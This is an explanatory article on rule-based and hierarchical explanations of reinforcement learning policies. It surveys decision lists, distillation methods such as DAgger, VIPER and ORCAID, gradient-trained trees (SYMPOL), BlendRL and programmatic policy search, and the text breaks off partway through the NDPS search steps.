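# Rule-based and hierarchical explanations for reinforcement learning policies

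## What rules and sub-tasks explain about a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers have used it to train systems that play Go, control robots and manage traffic. Training produces a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most recent work, a neural network computes this mapping using thousands or millions of unlabeled numbers.

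*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on making reinforcement learning agents understandable to people, and counted 88 that give the policy itself, or a stand-in for it, a readable form. Decision trees were the most common choice. Other researchers wrote policies as IF-THEN rules or short programs, or divided them into sub-tasks with names that a person would recognise. A reader learns different things about the same agent from rules than from sub-tasks.

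### The key and the door

In a common exercise, an agent starts in one of two rooms separated by a locked door. It has to pick up a key from the floor of that room, open the door and walk to a goal square in the other room. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes a public version of this task. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) built a smaller version in which a computer can list every possible situation. The numbers below come from that paper.

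A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the agent, the key, the door and the goal are, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open. Garrido-Merchán's version has 16,944 states that the agent can reach. An *action* is what the agent does next, and here there are six: four moves, one action for picking up the key and one for opening the door. After each action the environment hands back a number, the *reward*. Every step costs 0.01, and reaching the goal earns 1. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

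return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step collects a return of about 0.82, and one that needs twenty steps collects about 0.64. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, averaged over starting positions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state, π(a|s).

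This reward has no term for keys. The Farama Foundation's version gives even less guidance, because the reward is zero unless the agent succeeds, in which case it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). The agent has to discover that keys matter, and whatever it learns about them is stored in the network in a form that nobody designed.

A policy stored as network parameters is hard to read even when the network is small. In the Farama version of the task, the agent sees a seven-by-seven grid, with three numbers per square encoding the object there, its colour and the state of any door. The network turns numbers like these into a preference for one action through multiplication and addition. Garrido-Merchán's networks for this task have 12,038 parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. Holding the key must affect the calculation somewhere, since the agent behaves differently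 once it has the key, but no single parameter has to represent "holding the key".

Running a network in every state and recording its actions gives a complete description of its policy. Garrido-Merchán does this as the first step of his method, and the resulting table has 16,944 rows. Hardly anyone would understand the agent better from reading it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, make the same complaint about many of the decision trees that researchers extract from networks. The trees are explicit but too large, and a readable policy has to be small enough for a person to work through by hand.

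### The policy as four rules

A competent policy for the key-and-door task fits in four lines:

1. IF the door is open THEN go towards the goal.
2. IF holding the key and at the door THEN open it.
3. IF holding the key THEN go towards the door.
4. ELSE go towards the key.

Each line is a *rule*, which pairs a condition on the agent's situation with the action to take when the condition holds. The conditions consist of *predicates*, true-or-false statements such as "holding the key". The four lines together form a *decision list*: the agent checks the rules from the top and takes the action of the first one whose condition holds. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the form for sorting examples into two classes. It requires the last rule's condition to be always true, so an agent following such a list always has exactly one action to take.

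The meaning of a rule depends partly on its place in the list. An agent standing at the locked door with the key satisfies the conditions for both opening the door and walking towards it. It opens the door only because that rule comes earlier. Rivest suggested reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. Here, the general pattern is to go to the door when holding the key, and the exception is when the agent is already there. No rule below the top one can be fully understood in isolation, because it applies only when no earlier rule does. Written out in full, "IF holding the key THEN go towards the door" has the condition "the door is not open, and the agent holds the key, and it is not yet at the door".

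A *decision tree* avoids this by making every test explicit. For the same policy, the tree first tests whether the door is open. If it is, the agent goes towards the goal. If not, the tree tests whether the agent holds the key, and sends it towards the key if it does not. If the agent has the key, the tree tests whether it is at the door. The agent opens the door if it is there and walks towards it otherwise. Each path from the top of the tree to an action is a complete rule, and no two rules apply in the same situation, so a reader can understand each rule on its own. Rivest proved that a decision list can express any yes-or-no tree without using conditions longer than the tree's longest path, and that some lists can only be expressed by trees with paths longer than any of the list's conditions. Lists are therefore the more compact form.

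The four rules can also be read from the bottom up. Going to the key leads to holding the key, which is the condition for going to the door. Being at the door with the key is the condition for opening it, and an open door is the condition for heading to the goal. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, Nilsson designed ordered rule lists for mobile robots in which each action should bring about the condition of some rule higher in the list. Such a list contains an implicit plan. It also lets the agent recover from accidents. If the agent loses the key on the way to the door, the condition for going to the door is no longer true, and the last rule sends the agent back for the key.

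The four rules are only slightly tidier than those an algorithm finds. Garrido-Merchán extracted lists of six rules from his best-trained networks, and these solved the task from every starting position. He prints in full a list of eight rules extracted from a less well trained network. The first is to move towards the goal if a path exists, which can only happen once the door is open. The next four are to pick up the key, walk to the key, open the door and walk to the door. The rest are leftovers that no person would write, including a final rule that can never take effect because the rule above it has no condition.

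Both versions rely on phrases like "go towards". Garrido-Merchán's program implements that phrase with a search for the shortest path, and the whole program is 133 lines long. *Decision Rules*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, says rules are probably the most interpretable prediction models, provided that their features are intelligible, their conditions are short and there are few rules.

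Agents that learn rules are much older than the present interest in explaining them. In 1976, John Holland proposed learning classifier systems, in which an evolutionary search improves a population of IF-THEN rules. Two years later, the first working system learned a maze with seven locations (Bull, 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*). *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop and Gallagher, 2023) counts these systems as explainable AI because they consist of rules. Another precursor is *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001), whose agents reason about objects and the relations between them instead of raw data.

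### The policy as three sub-tasks

The same behaviour can also be divided by purpose into getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. Each of these is a *sub-task*, a part of the task with its own goal. A *skill* (or option, in the technical literature) is a policy that carries out one sub-task and then hands back control. A *hierarchical policy* has an upper level that chooses among skills and a lower level that carries them out. Researchers developed hierarchical policies to help agents perform and generalise better on tasks that can be divided into parts, as Saulières notes, rather than to explain behaviour.

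In the example, each rule belongs to one sub-task. The rule for going to the key belongs to "get the key", the rule for going to the goal belongs to "reach the goal", and the two rules about the door belong to "open the door". One could also write the upper level as a decision list: IF the door is open THEN run "reach the goal", IF holding the key THEN run "open the door", ELSE run "get the key". Nilsson's formalism allows this because an action in one of his lists can be another list. But neither level of a hierarchical policy has to consist of rules. Both can be neural networks, in which case a person can read only the names of the skills.

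Suppose the agent is carrying the key, stands three squares to the left of the locked door, and moves right. According to the decision list, it moves right because it has the key and is not yet at the door. The list also shows that without the key, the agent would have headed for the key instead. According to the sub-tasks, the agent moves right because it is opening the door. This also gives the purpose of the next few moves, which a reader of the rules has to work out by tracing how one condition leads to another. If a network chooses the moves inside the skill, however, the sub-task does not explain why the agent moved right rather than up. It also does not explain why the agent is opening the door rather than doing something else, unless the upper level is readable too.

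Rules are good for explaining when an agent takes an action and what would make it act differently, while sub-tasks are good for explaining what larger task the action serves.

### Local and global, intrinsic and post-hoc

The literature classifies explanations by scope and by origin. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, and a *global* explanation for the whole policy. An *intrinsic* explanation is part of how the policy works, while a *post-hoc* explanation is constructed afterwards for a policy that works differently. If the four rules control the agent, they are an intrinsic explanation. If a network controls the agent and someone fits four rules to its choices, the explanation is post-hoc and can be wrong. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, still describes this scheme as commonly used.

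Puiutta and Veith (2020) applied the scheme to a selection of methods in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They classified the work of Verma and colleagues (2018), who search for a readable program that behaves like a trained network, as intrinsic and global. They classified the work of Shu and colleagues (2017), who build a hierarchical policy out of skills named by short instructions, as intrinsic and local. The two probably differ in scope because a program lays out the entire policy, while an instruction such as "find blue" tells an observer what the agent is doing during one stretch of behaviour.

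Later surveys classify the same work differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classifies the method of Verma and colleagues as post-hoc because it converts an existing network into a readable format, and groups it with explanations of single actions. Saulières also treats the resulting program as a substitute for the network, but classifies it as an explanation of the whole policy. He places the method of Shu and colleagues among inherently understandable policies, again at the level of the whole policy.

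Most of this disagreement goes away once we specify how people use the result. Verma and colleagues derive a program from a network. If people run the program in place of the network, the policy is its own explanation, but if they keep running the network and use the program to understand it, the explanation is an approximation. Milani and colleagues point out that such an explanation describes the approximating model, not the original policy.

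Whether an explanation is local or global also depends on how it is used. In the key-and-door example, the one rule that decided a move is a local explanation of that move, and the list of four rules is a global explanation of the policy. Saulières classifies readable policies as explanations of the policy because the readable policy is the main result, and an explanation of any single action follows from it. Puiutta and Veith's table is consistent with this, since it lists two kinds of decision tree under both local and global. Calling a program "global" and a set of named skills "local" is a reasonable description of what each is best at, but I would not rely much on these labels as properties of the methods.

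Puiutta and Veith also proposed a definition of *interpretability*, a term the field had used without an agreed meaning. They define it as the ability to extract or generate explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that people, including non-experts, understand them and can "ultimately" predict the model's behaviour. Requiring prediction makes the definition demanding, because a reader can find an explanation clear and still predict wrongly.

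Suppose the door is already open when the agent starts, and the key is still on the floor. A reader of the four rules can predict that the agent will ignore the key and go straight to the goal, because the rule about the open door comes first. A reader who knows only the names of the three sub-tasks and their usual order would probably expect the agent to fetch the key anyway. That reader would also need to know how the upper level chooses between the sub-tasks to predict correctly.

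## Learning decision trees and rule lists

The four rules for the key-and-door task are easy to write by hand, but most tasks are too complicated for that, so an algorithm has to find the rules. It can train a readable policy, the *student*, to imitate a neural policy that already performs well, the *teacher*, which is called *distillation*. It can also train the rules directly on reward, without a teacher.

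Saulières counts 17 works that fit decision trees to a teacher and 10 that learn them directly. For rules, 2 works use a teacher and 12 learn directly. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) justify training a network first by drawing on earlier work on compressing networks, which held that deep networks do better than simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, and that a simpler model can often represent the same behaviour once someone has found it. Their results on cart-pole, a task in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart it stands on, fit this idea. A tree with three nodes, fitted to a trained network, earned the maximum reward of 200, while an older method that trained a tree without a teacher had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 attempts at the task.

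### Fitting a tree to a network

In its simplest form, distillation takes four steps:

1. Run the teacher in the environment many times.
2. At every step, record the situation and the action that the teacher chose.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the situation.
4. Read off the rules, one for each path from the top of the tree to an action.

The third step is ordinary supervised learning, for which most researchers use CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every available test, such as "the pole leans more than 5 degrees to the right", and keeps the one that best separates the recorded actions. It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, until a group consists almost entirely of one action or the tree reaches a size limit. With a generous limit, the tree copies the teacher closely but is too large to read, so the user has to decide how much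 accuracy to give up for a shorter tree.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student can match its teacher on nearly all the recorded situations and still perform badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. Their teacher was a planning algorithm that could simulate the consequences of each button press. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the recordings contained no examples of Mario standing against one. The student was slightly less accurate, so it often ended up against an obstacle and stayed stuck. More recordings of the teacher didn't help because they had no examples of this situation either.

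The loss can be much larger than the student's error rate suggests. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher, measured on the situations that the teacher visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task and J the total cost of a policy, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can take it into unfamiliar states and spoil all the remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound allows an extra loss of 10. If the student recovered at once from every mistake, the extra loss would be about 0.1. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

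Their remedy is *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger. The first round is the same as before: run the teacher, record its choices and fit a student. Each later round then does the following:

1. Run the current student and record the situations it gets into.
2. Work out which action the teacher would have taken in each of those situations.
3. Add these pairs to everything recorded so far, and fit a new student to the whole collection.

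After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the student that did best on a validation test. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the second step as checking whether the expert agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead. The training data therefore consists of situations the student reached, labelled with the teacher's answers. If Mario gets stuck against a wall in one round, the next student trains on examples of how to get away from it. DAgger is well suited to distillation because a neural teacher can label thousands of situations in seconds, which would be tedious for a human expert.

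In a kart-racing game with a human expert, Ross and colleagues found that a student trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The theoretical guarantee also improves, to

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant,

where ε now measures errors on situations that the students themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Where the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. Where one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when the pole falls over, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

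### Weighting the situations that matter: VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements between student and teacher as equally bad. A trained network often contains enough information to tell the serious ones from the harmless ones, and VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this information. Let Q(s, a) be the return that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s and then does what the teacher would do. Let V(s) be the return if it follows the teacher from the start. VIPER gives each situation the weight

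w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

with the minimum taken over all actions a. The weight is the loss from the worst possible mistake in that situation. In each round, VIPER collects data as DAgger does, and then draws the training examples for the tree with probability proportional to their weights. CART itself needs no change. Some training methods produce a network that outputs only action probabilities and no Q. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, so a situation gets a high weight if the network almost rules out some action there.

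In the key-and-door task, the weights would be nearly equal, since the worst move usually wastes two steps, which lowers the return by about 0.04 for an agent ten steps from the goal. In cart-pole, the weights vary widely, because either push is fine when the pole is upright and still, but a wrong push when the pole is about to tip loses all the remaining reward.

Bastani and colleagues built an artificial example in which choosing the student that most often matches the teacher's actions gives the worse policy. It works like a corridor with a side door near the left end. The door leads to a reward of T, and the right end of the corridor gives a slightly smaller reward, T − α, where α is less than 1. The teacher walks left to the door and goes through it. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it receives no reward.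 One that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but receives T − α. VIPER selects the second student because it gives the mistake at the door far more weight than the others.

The weighting also produced much smaller trees than DAgger. On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, the teacher always achieved the maximum score of 21. VIPER needed 769 nodes to match it, six times the 127 it needed for a score of 20. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a score of 21 and 3,459 for a score of 20. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

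VIPER was designed to produce policies that a computer could check. The most complete check was on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, where the agent only has to keep the ball from getting past its paddle. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, Bastani and colleagues could express "the agent never loses" as a logical formula and use an automatic solver to search for exceptions. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top that selected a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the agent never loses, provided that the ball starts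 in the upper half of the screen and moves vertically at no less than a minimum speed.

The original network did not make this mistake, but nobody could determine whether it made others. A proof about a tree applies only to that tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network.

The other proofs were narrower. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used the solver to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor the tree fitted to it was stable, in the sense of settling at the goal, so they trained another tree on a conventional controller. They proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the upright position, again under an approximation. They had no model of how Atari Pong works, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree wins. Instead, for five randomly chosen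 situations, they measured how much the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds per situation. A comparable tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A solver can check VIPER's deeper trees in seconds, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they are too long for a person to work through. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were smaller than DAgger's but did not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

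### Slanted boundaries and formulas: ORCAID

These trees are large partly because each test uses a single feature. Suppose the correct policy is to push right whenever the pole's angle plus half its speed exceeds some value. On a graph of angle against speed, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is a slanted line. Since each test can use only the angle or only the speed, the tree has to approximate this line with a staircase, and each stair takes another test. The trees also grow when a task requires a continuous output, as many control tasks do, such as the force to apply to a joint. An ordinary tree stores one fixed value at the end of each path, so it needs many paths to approximate a smooth response.

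Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, address both problems. Their rules have the form

IF w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ b THEN action = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where the x's are features of the situation. A rule may combine several such conditions, and it has a separate formula for each component of the action. Trees with tests on weighted sums are known as *oblique* trees.

The method first runs the teacher and groups the situations it visits into clusters. A robot spends much of its time in a few postures, so without clustering those postures would dominate the fit. It then samples new situations by adding random noise to the cluster centres, and records the teacher's action in each.

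Next, the method builds the tree. To find a split, it draws random planes through the data, fits a linear formula to the actions on each side of each plane, and computes the average squared error, weighted by the number of points on each side. It keeps the plane with the lowest error and, if that error is still too high, improves the plane with an evolutionary search. At each leaf, it drops features from the formula as long as the error hardly rises.

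The method then merges two neighbouring regions if a single formula fits both about as well as their separate formulas did, and it simplifies the combined conditions with a standard procedure from circuit design. The process runs inside a DAgger loop that adds only the situations where the student's and teacher's actions differ by more than half the range of possible actions.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues illustrate the result with Mountain Car. A car sits at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. ORCAID reduces the teacher's policy to two rules, which perform as well as the network:

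1. IF c₀ or c₂ or c₃ THEN acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4
2. ELSE acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

Here x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and c₀, c₂ and c₃ are inequalities on weighted sums of the two. The method scales both features to lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. The policy therefore accelerates to the right in one region and to the left everywhere else. To know when the car changes direction, a reader still has to work through the three inequalities. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure a policy's size by counting the coefficients in its conditions, the uses of conditions in its rules and the coefficients in its formulas, which gives 16 for this policy.

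They tested ORCAID on nine control tasks against three other students. The first was an ordinary decision tree trained with DAgger, which is roughly VIPER without the weights. The second was Cubist, an older rule learner that puts a linear formula in each rule but tests only one feature in each condition. The third was RuleFit, which uses rules as extra yes-or-no inputs to a single linear formula. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of the teacher's, with the student's size in brackets. Each figure is an average over nine runs.

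| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 (24) | 99 (185) | 97 (49) | 82 (61) |
| Pendulum | 92 (59) | 93 (1,625) | 95 (250) | 60 (43) |
| Lunar Lander | 90 (316) | 39 (4,099) | 88 (1,161) | 79 (137) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 (19) | 85 (848) | 82 (27) | 78 (61) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 (146) | 5 (4,147) | 69 (1,595) | 7 (94) |
| Reacher | 80 (457) | 56 (3,328) | 81 (4,820) | 42 (212) |
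| Swimmer | 90 (62) | 95 (2,384) | 101 (2,761) | 87 (109) |
| Hopper | 89 (720) | 17 (4,238) | 86 (850) | 85 (287) |
| Half Cheetah | 78 (3,215) | 47 (6,032) | 85 (7,500) | 46 (721) |

ORCAID has the highest return on three of the nine tasks, and only on the Inverted Double Pendulum is its lead over Cubist clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Cubist also imitates the teacher more accurately on seven tasks, with one tie. ORCAID's real advantage is size. Its policies are smaller than Cubist's on every task, by a factor of 45 on Swimmer and by very little on Hopper. They are also smaller than the decision trees on every task, and those trees fail badly on several of them. Half Cheetah is the hardest of the nine, with 17 numbers describing the situation and six to choose at each step. ORCAID's policy for it has a size of 3,215, which nobody is going to read, and it still loses about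 a fifth of the teacher's return. (Elsewhere in the paper the return on this task is 75% or 84% of the teacher's.)

In the experiments, removing the DAgger loop cut the return on Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links that has to propel itself forward, from 90% of the teacher's return to 72%. Removing it made no difference on Pendulum.

The rules also helped find faults in the teacher. Many of these tasks are symmetrical, so a rule that works when a joint bends one way should also work, in mirror image, when it bends the other way. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored randomly chosen rules, forced the network to obey them and checked whether its return rose. On Swimmer, the return rose in 61% of trials, by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry. On Reacher, a robot arm that moves to a target, they found no improvement.

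To compare readability, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used language models as judges. Six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, received the text of two policies without information about their performance. Each model scored both policies from 1 to 5 on fifteen questions, such as how easily someone could diagnose a failure, and then chose a winner. ORCAID won every verdict against decision trees on seven tasks, and half of the verdicts on Hopper and Half Cheetah. It averaged 4.3 on Mountain Car, compared with 2.1 for the tree, but the tree scored higher on Half Cheetah, 3.0 to 2.6.

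These scores are weak evidence that people would find the rules readable. A language model can take in 200 lines of nested conditions at once, which a person can't, and it may rate a policy as clear simply because it is short. ORCAID's policy was always "Model A", so any tendency to favour the first option would have helped it. On Half Cheetah, ORCAID scored 2.6 next to a decision tree and 3.5 next to a Cubist policy, which suggests that the judges scored each policy relative to the other in the pair rather than against a fixed standard of readability. The paper leaves a comparison with human judgments to future work. It also covers only deterministic teachers, and the DAgger loop needs the teacher to remain available for new queries.

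### Why rules resist gradient descent

A student policy only approximates its teacher. Training rules directly on reward would make a student unnecessary, but the usual training method does not work on rules.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the result, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many times. This does not work directly on a rule such as "IF the pole leans more than 5 degrees to the right THEN push right". Moving the threshold to 5.01 degrees leaves the action unchanged in almost every recorded situation, so the calculated gradient is zero and the algorithm has no direction in which to move the threshold. In the rare situation where the pole leans 5.005 degrees, the action switches abruptly, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Choosing which feature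 to test is harder still, because no series of small steps leads from testing the pole's angle to testing the cart's speed.

Some researchers use evolutionary search or integer programming instead of gradients. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) consider such methods generally slower and harder to combine with standard training algorithms. Verma and colleagues also search without gradients, looking for short programs with the help of a teacher.

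Milani and colleagues' survey describes how Topin and colleagues (2021) changed the task by giving the agent extra actions for choosing which feature to test next. A neural network can learn to use these actions through ordinary training, and its choices define a decision tree for the original task. However, the modified task is harder to learn than the original, which Marton and colleagues say limits the method to very simple problems.

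### Fuzzy rules and soft trees

Another option is to make the rules smooth. In a *fuzzy* rule, a condition can be partly true. A pole that leans slightly to the right might satisfy "leaning right" to degree 0.7 and "leaning left" to degree 0.3. Suppose one rule is to push right with a force of 10 if the pole is leaning right, and another is to push left with a force of 10 if it is leaning left. In a common scheme, the agent weights each push by its degree and pushes right with a force of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A small change in a rule then produces a small change in the action. Hein and colleagues (2017) learned reinforcement learning policies of this type, and Milani and colleagues consider the ability to reason approximately to be the advantage of such policies over decision trees. The drawback is that no single rule decides the action, so to explain a push of 4, a reader has to know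 how far each condition held and do the calculation.

Silva and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to trees. In a *soft* or differentiable decision tree, each test produces a number between 0 and 1, calculated with the S-shaped function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is a weighted sum of the features minus a threshold. When z is well above zero, nearly all the weight goes down one branch, and when z is close to zero, both branches receive about half. Each end point of the tree contributes to the action in proportion to the weight that reaches it. Every part of this calculation has a slope, so gradient descent can train the whole tree.

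The trained tree is hard to read, because every test may involve every feature and every path is always partly active. Silva and colleagues therefore convert it into an ordinary tree, which loses information in two ways. First, the ordinary tree keeps only one feature per test, so a test that uses 0.6 times the pole's angle plus 0.4 times its speed loses the speed. Second, the ordinary tree follows only one branch at each test. When z is 0.1, the soft tree sends about 52% of the weight one way and 48% the other, and its action is a compromise between the two branches, whereas the ordinary tree takes the first branch completely. Training optimised the compromise, so the ordinary tree may not perform well. Milani and colleagues note that the conversion reduces performance, and Marton and colleagues show a severe drop on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there.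 Marton and colleagues found a similar drop when they distilled a tree from a network.

### Training an ordinary tree directly: SYMPOL

The method that Marton and colleagues propose, SYMPOL, keeps the tree in its ordinary form throughout training and changes only the way it calculates gradients. For each test, the algorithm stores a score for every feature and a threshold for every feature. The feature with the highest score is the one that the test uses. The outcome of the test is

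round(σ(feature − threshold)),

which is 1 if the feature exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, exactly as in any decision tree. The agent always acts on these hard outcomes. When the algorithm calculates gradients, however, it leaves out the rounding and the selection of the highest score, and uses the slopes of the smooth functions underneath. This trick, the *straight-through operator*, gives gradients that are strictly speaking wrong but usually point in a helpful direction. Over many updates, the score of another feature can overtake the current one, and the test then switches to that feature.

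A tree trained this way is less stable than a neural network because changing the top test sends many situations down different paths at once. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate returns during training, but this doesn't make the resulting tree less readable because the network plays no part in choosing actions after training.

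SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with roughly 1,000 for VIPER. Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL's trees performed comparably to policies without a size limit in most environments, and better in environments with categorical features. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that covers the method, reports that SYMPOL earned significantly higher rewards than other ways of learning trees on several tasks, with the clearest gains on Lunar Lander and a continuous-action version of Pendulum. Both works emphasise that SYMPOL has no information loss, which is true by construction because the tree that earned the reward in training is the tree that people read. However, a small tree cannot necessarily do everything a network can, and a task that needs a complicated policy will still require a trade-off between performance and tree size.

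### Weighted logic rules with a network beside them: BlendRL

Gradient descent has no trouble with rules if someone else writes them and training only has to decide how much each one counts. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, take this approach with Atari games. One of their rules for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, is

0.73: go up IF the oxygen is empty.

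The number in front is the rule's weight. A smooth function uses the oxygen level on the screen to calculate how true "the oxygen is empty" is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent combines the weights and the degrees of truth into a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to raise the return. Researchers call this *differentiable logic*. The difficult discrete choice of which rules to consider is made before training. In BlendRL, the language model GPT-4o writes the rules and the functions that evaluate their conditions, given a description of the game and an example set of rules from an earlier system.

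Rules of this kind are good at deciding where to go and poor at quick reactions, such as dodging a thrown coconut. Shindo and colleagues therefore train a neural policy at the same time and mix the two:

π(a|s) = β × π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β) × π_logic(a|s).

The share β changes from moment to moment, and weighted rules can set it. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders past hostile monkeys, the trained agent has a rule with weight 0.78 that favours the network when a monkey is close, another with weight 0.51 that does the same for a nearby coconut, and one with weight 0.11 that favours the logic rules when nothing is around. In both Kangaroo and Seaquest, agents that set β with readable rules outperformed agents that set it with a network.

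Shindo and colleagues compared BlendRL with two neural methods and five symbolic ones. On a scale where a human player scores 100, BlendRL scored 474.4 on Kangaroo, and the best of the other methods scored 149.7. On Seaquest the scores were 94.7 and 61.3, and on Donkey Kong they were 48.4 and 28.4. NUDGE, the earlier system that supplied the example, uses only weighted logic rules and did well only on Kangaroo, where it scored 112.1. It scored −3.6 on Seaquest and 1.7 on Donkey Kong.

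Most of BlendRL's gain over NUDGE on the other two games therefore depends on the network, which nobody can read. The mixing rules do show when the network has more weight in the policy. In Kangaroo, this happens when a monkey or a coconut is close, so the rules can explain why the agent walked to a ladder and climbed it, but they reveal little about why it punched at one moment and dodged at the next.

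## Searching for a readable program: Verma et al. (2018)

BlendRL gets its rules from a language model, but an algorithm can also search for them. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) built such an algorithm, *neurally directed program search* (NDPS), and tested it mainly on driving a simulated racing car. A person describes the general form of the policy, and NDPS finds a complete program of that form, with its conditions, formulas and numbers. The researchers named the framework PIRL, after the paper's title.

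### The language and the sketch

A *programmatic policy* is a policy written as a short program in a restricted language. The PIRL language has numbers, sensor readings, arithmetic, comparisons and IF-THEN-ELSE, plus two operations on past readings. *Peek* returns a single reading, such as the latest or the one before it, and *fold* combines a series of readings into one number, for example by adding them up. A program can therefore respond to changes in the readings as well as to their current values. Formally, the policy maps a *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far, to the next action.

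Even a small language permits a vast number of programs, nearly all of them useless. A person therefore writes a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. For the racing car, Verma and colleagues based the sketch on PID control, an engineering technique for keeping a quantity near a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. A PID controller adds up three terms: the present gap between the target and the reading, the gap accumulated over the recent past, and the rate at which the reading is changing. In plain notation, the sketch is:

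- controller = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of the last five gaps) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)
- condition = a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings, plus a constant, is above zero; or two conditions joined by AND or OR
- program = a controller; or IF condition THEN program ELSE program

The last line refers to itself, so a program can have branches inside branches. The experiments allowed up to five nested IFs. The sketch doesn't specify which sensors to read, how many branches to use or what most of the numbers should be, so the algorithm searches for these.

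Let R(e) be the expected return of a program e, and let S be the sketch. The aim is to find

e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e that S allows.

The sketch makes the search feasible and defines what counts as readable. PIRL has no separate measure of readability, so a badly chosen sketch could lead to an unreadable program that still meets the definition.

### How the search works

Making small changes to a program and keeping the ones that raise its return works poorly, because the return can vary irregularly between similar programs. A slightly different number in the steering formula may make the car hit a wall at the first bend, and the resulting low return is little help in correcting the formula.

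NDPS gets a better signal from a trained network, the teacher. It measures how far a program's actions are from the teacher's:

d(e) = Σ |e(h) − N(h)|,

where N is the teacher and the sum runs over a collection H of recorded histories. Every recorded situation contributes its own error to this sum, so the algorithm does not have to work out which of many actions caused a crash. The search then goes as follows:

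1. Train a neural policy in the usual way. For the racing car, this was done with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions such as steering angles.
2. Let the network drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions. These records are the first version of H.
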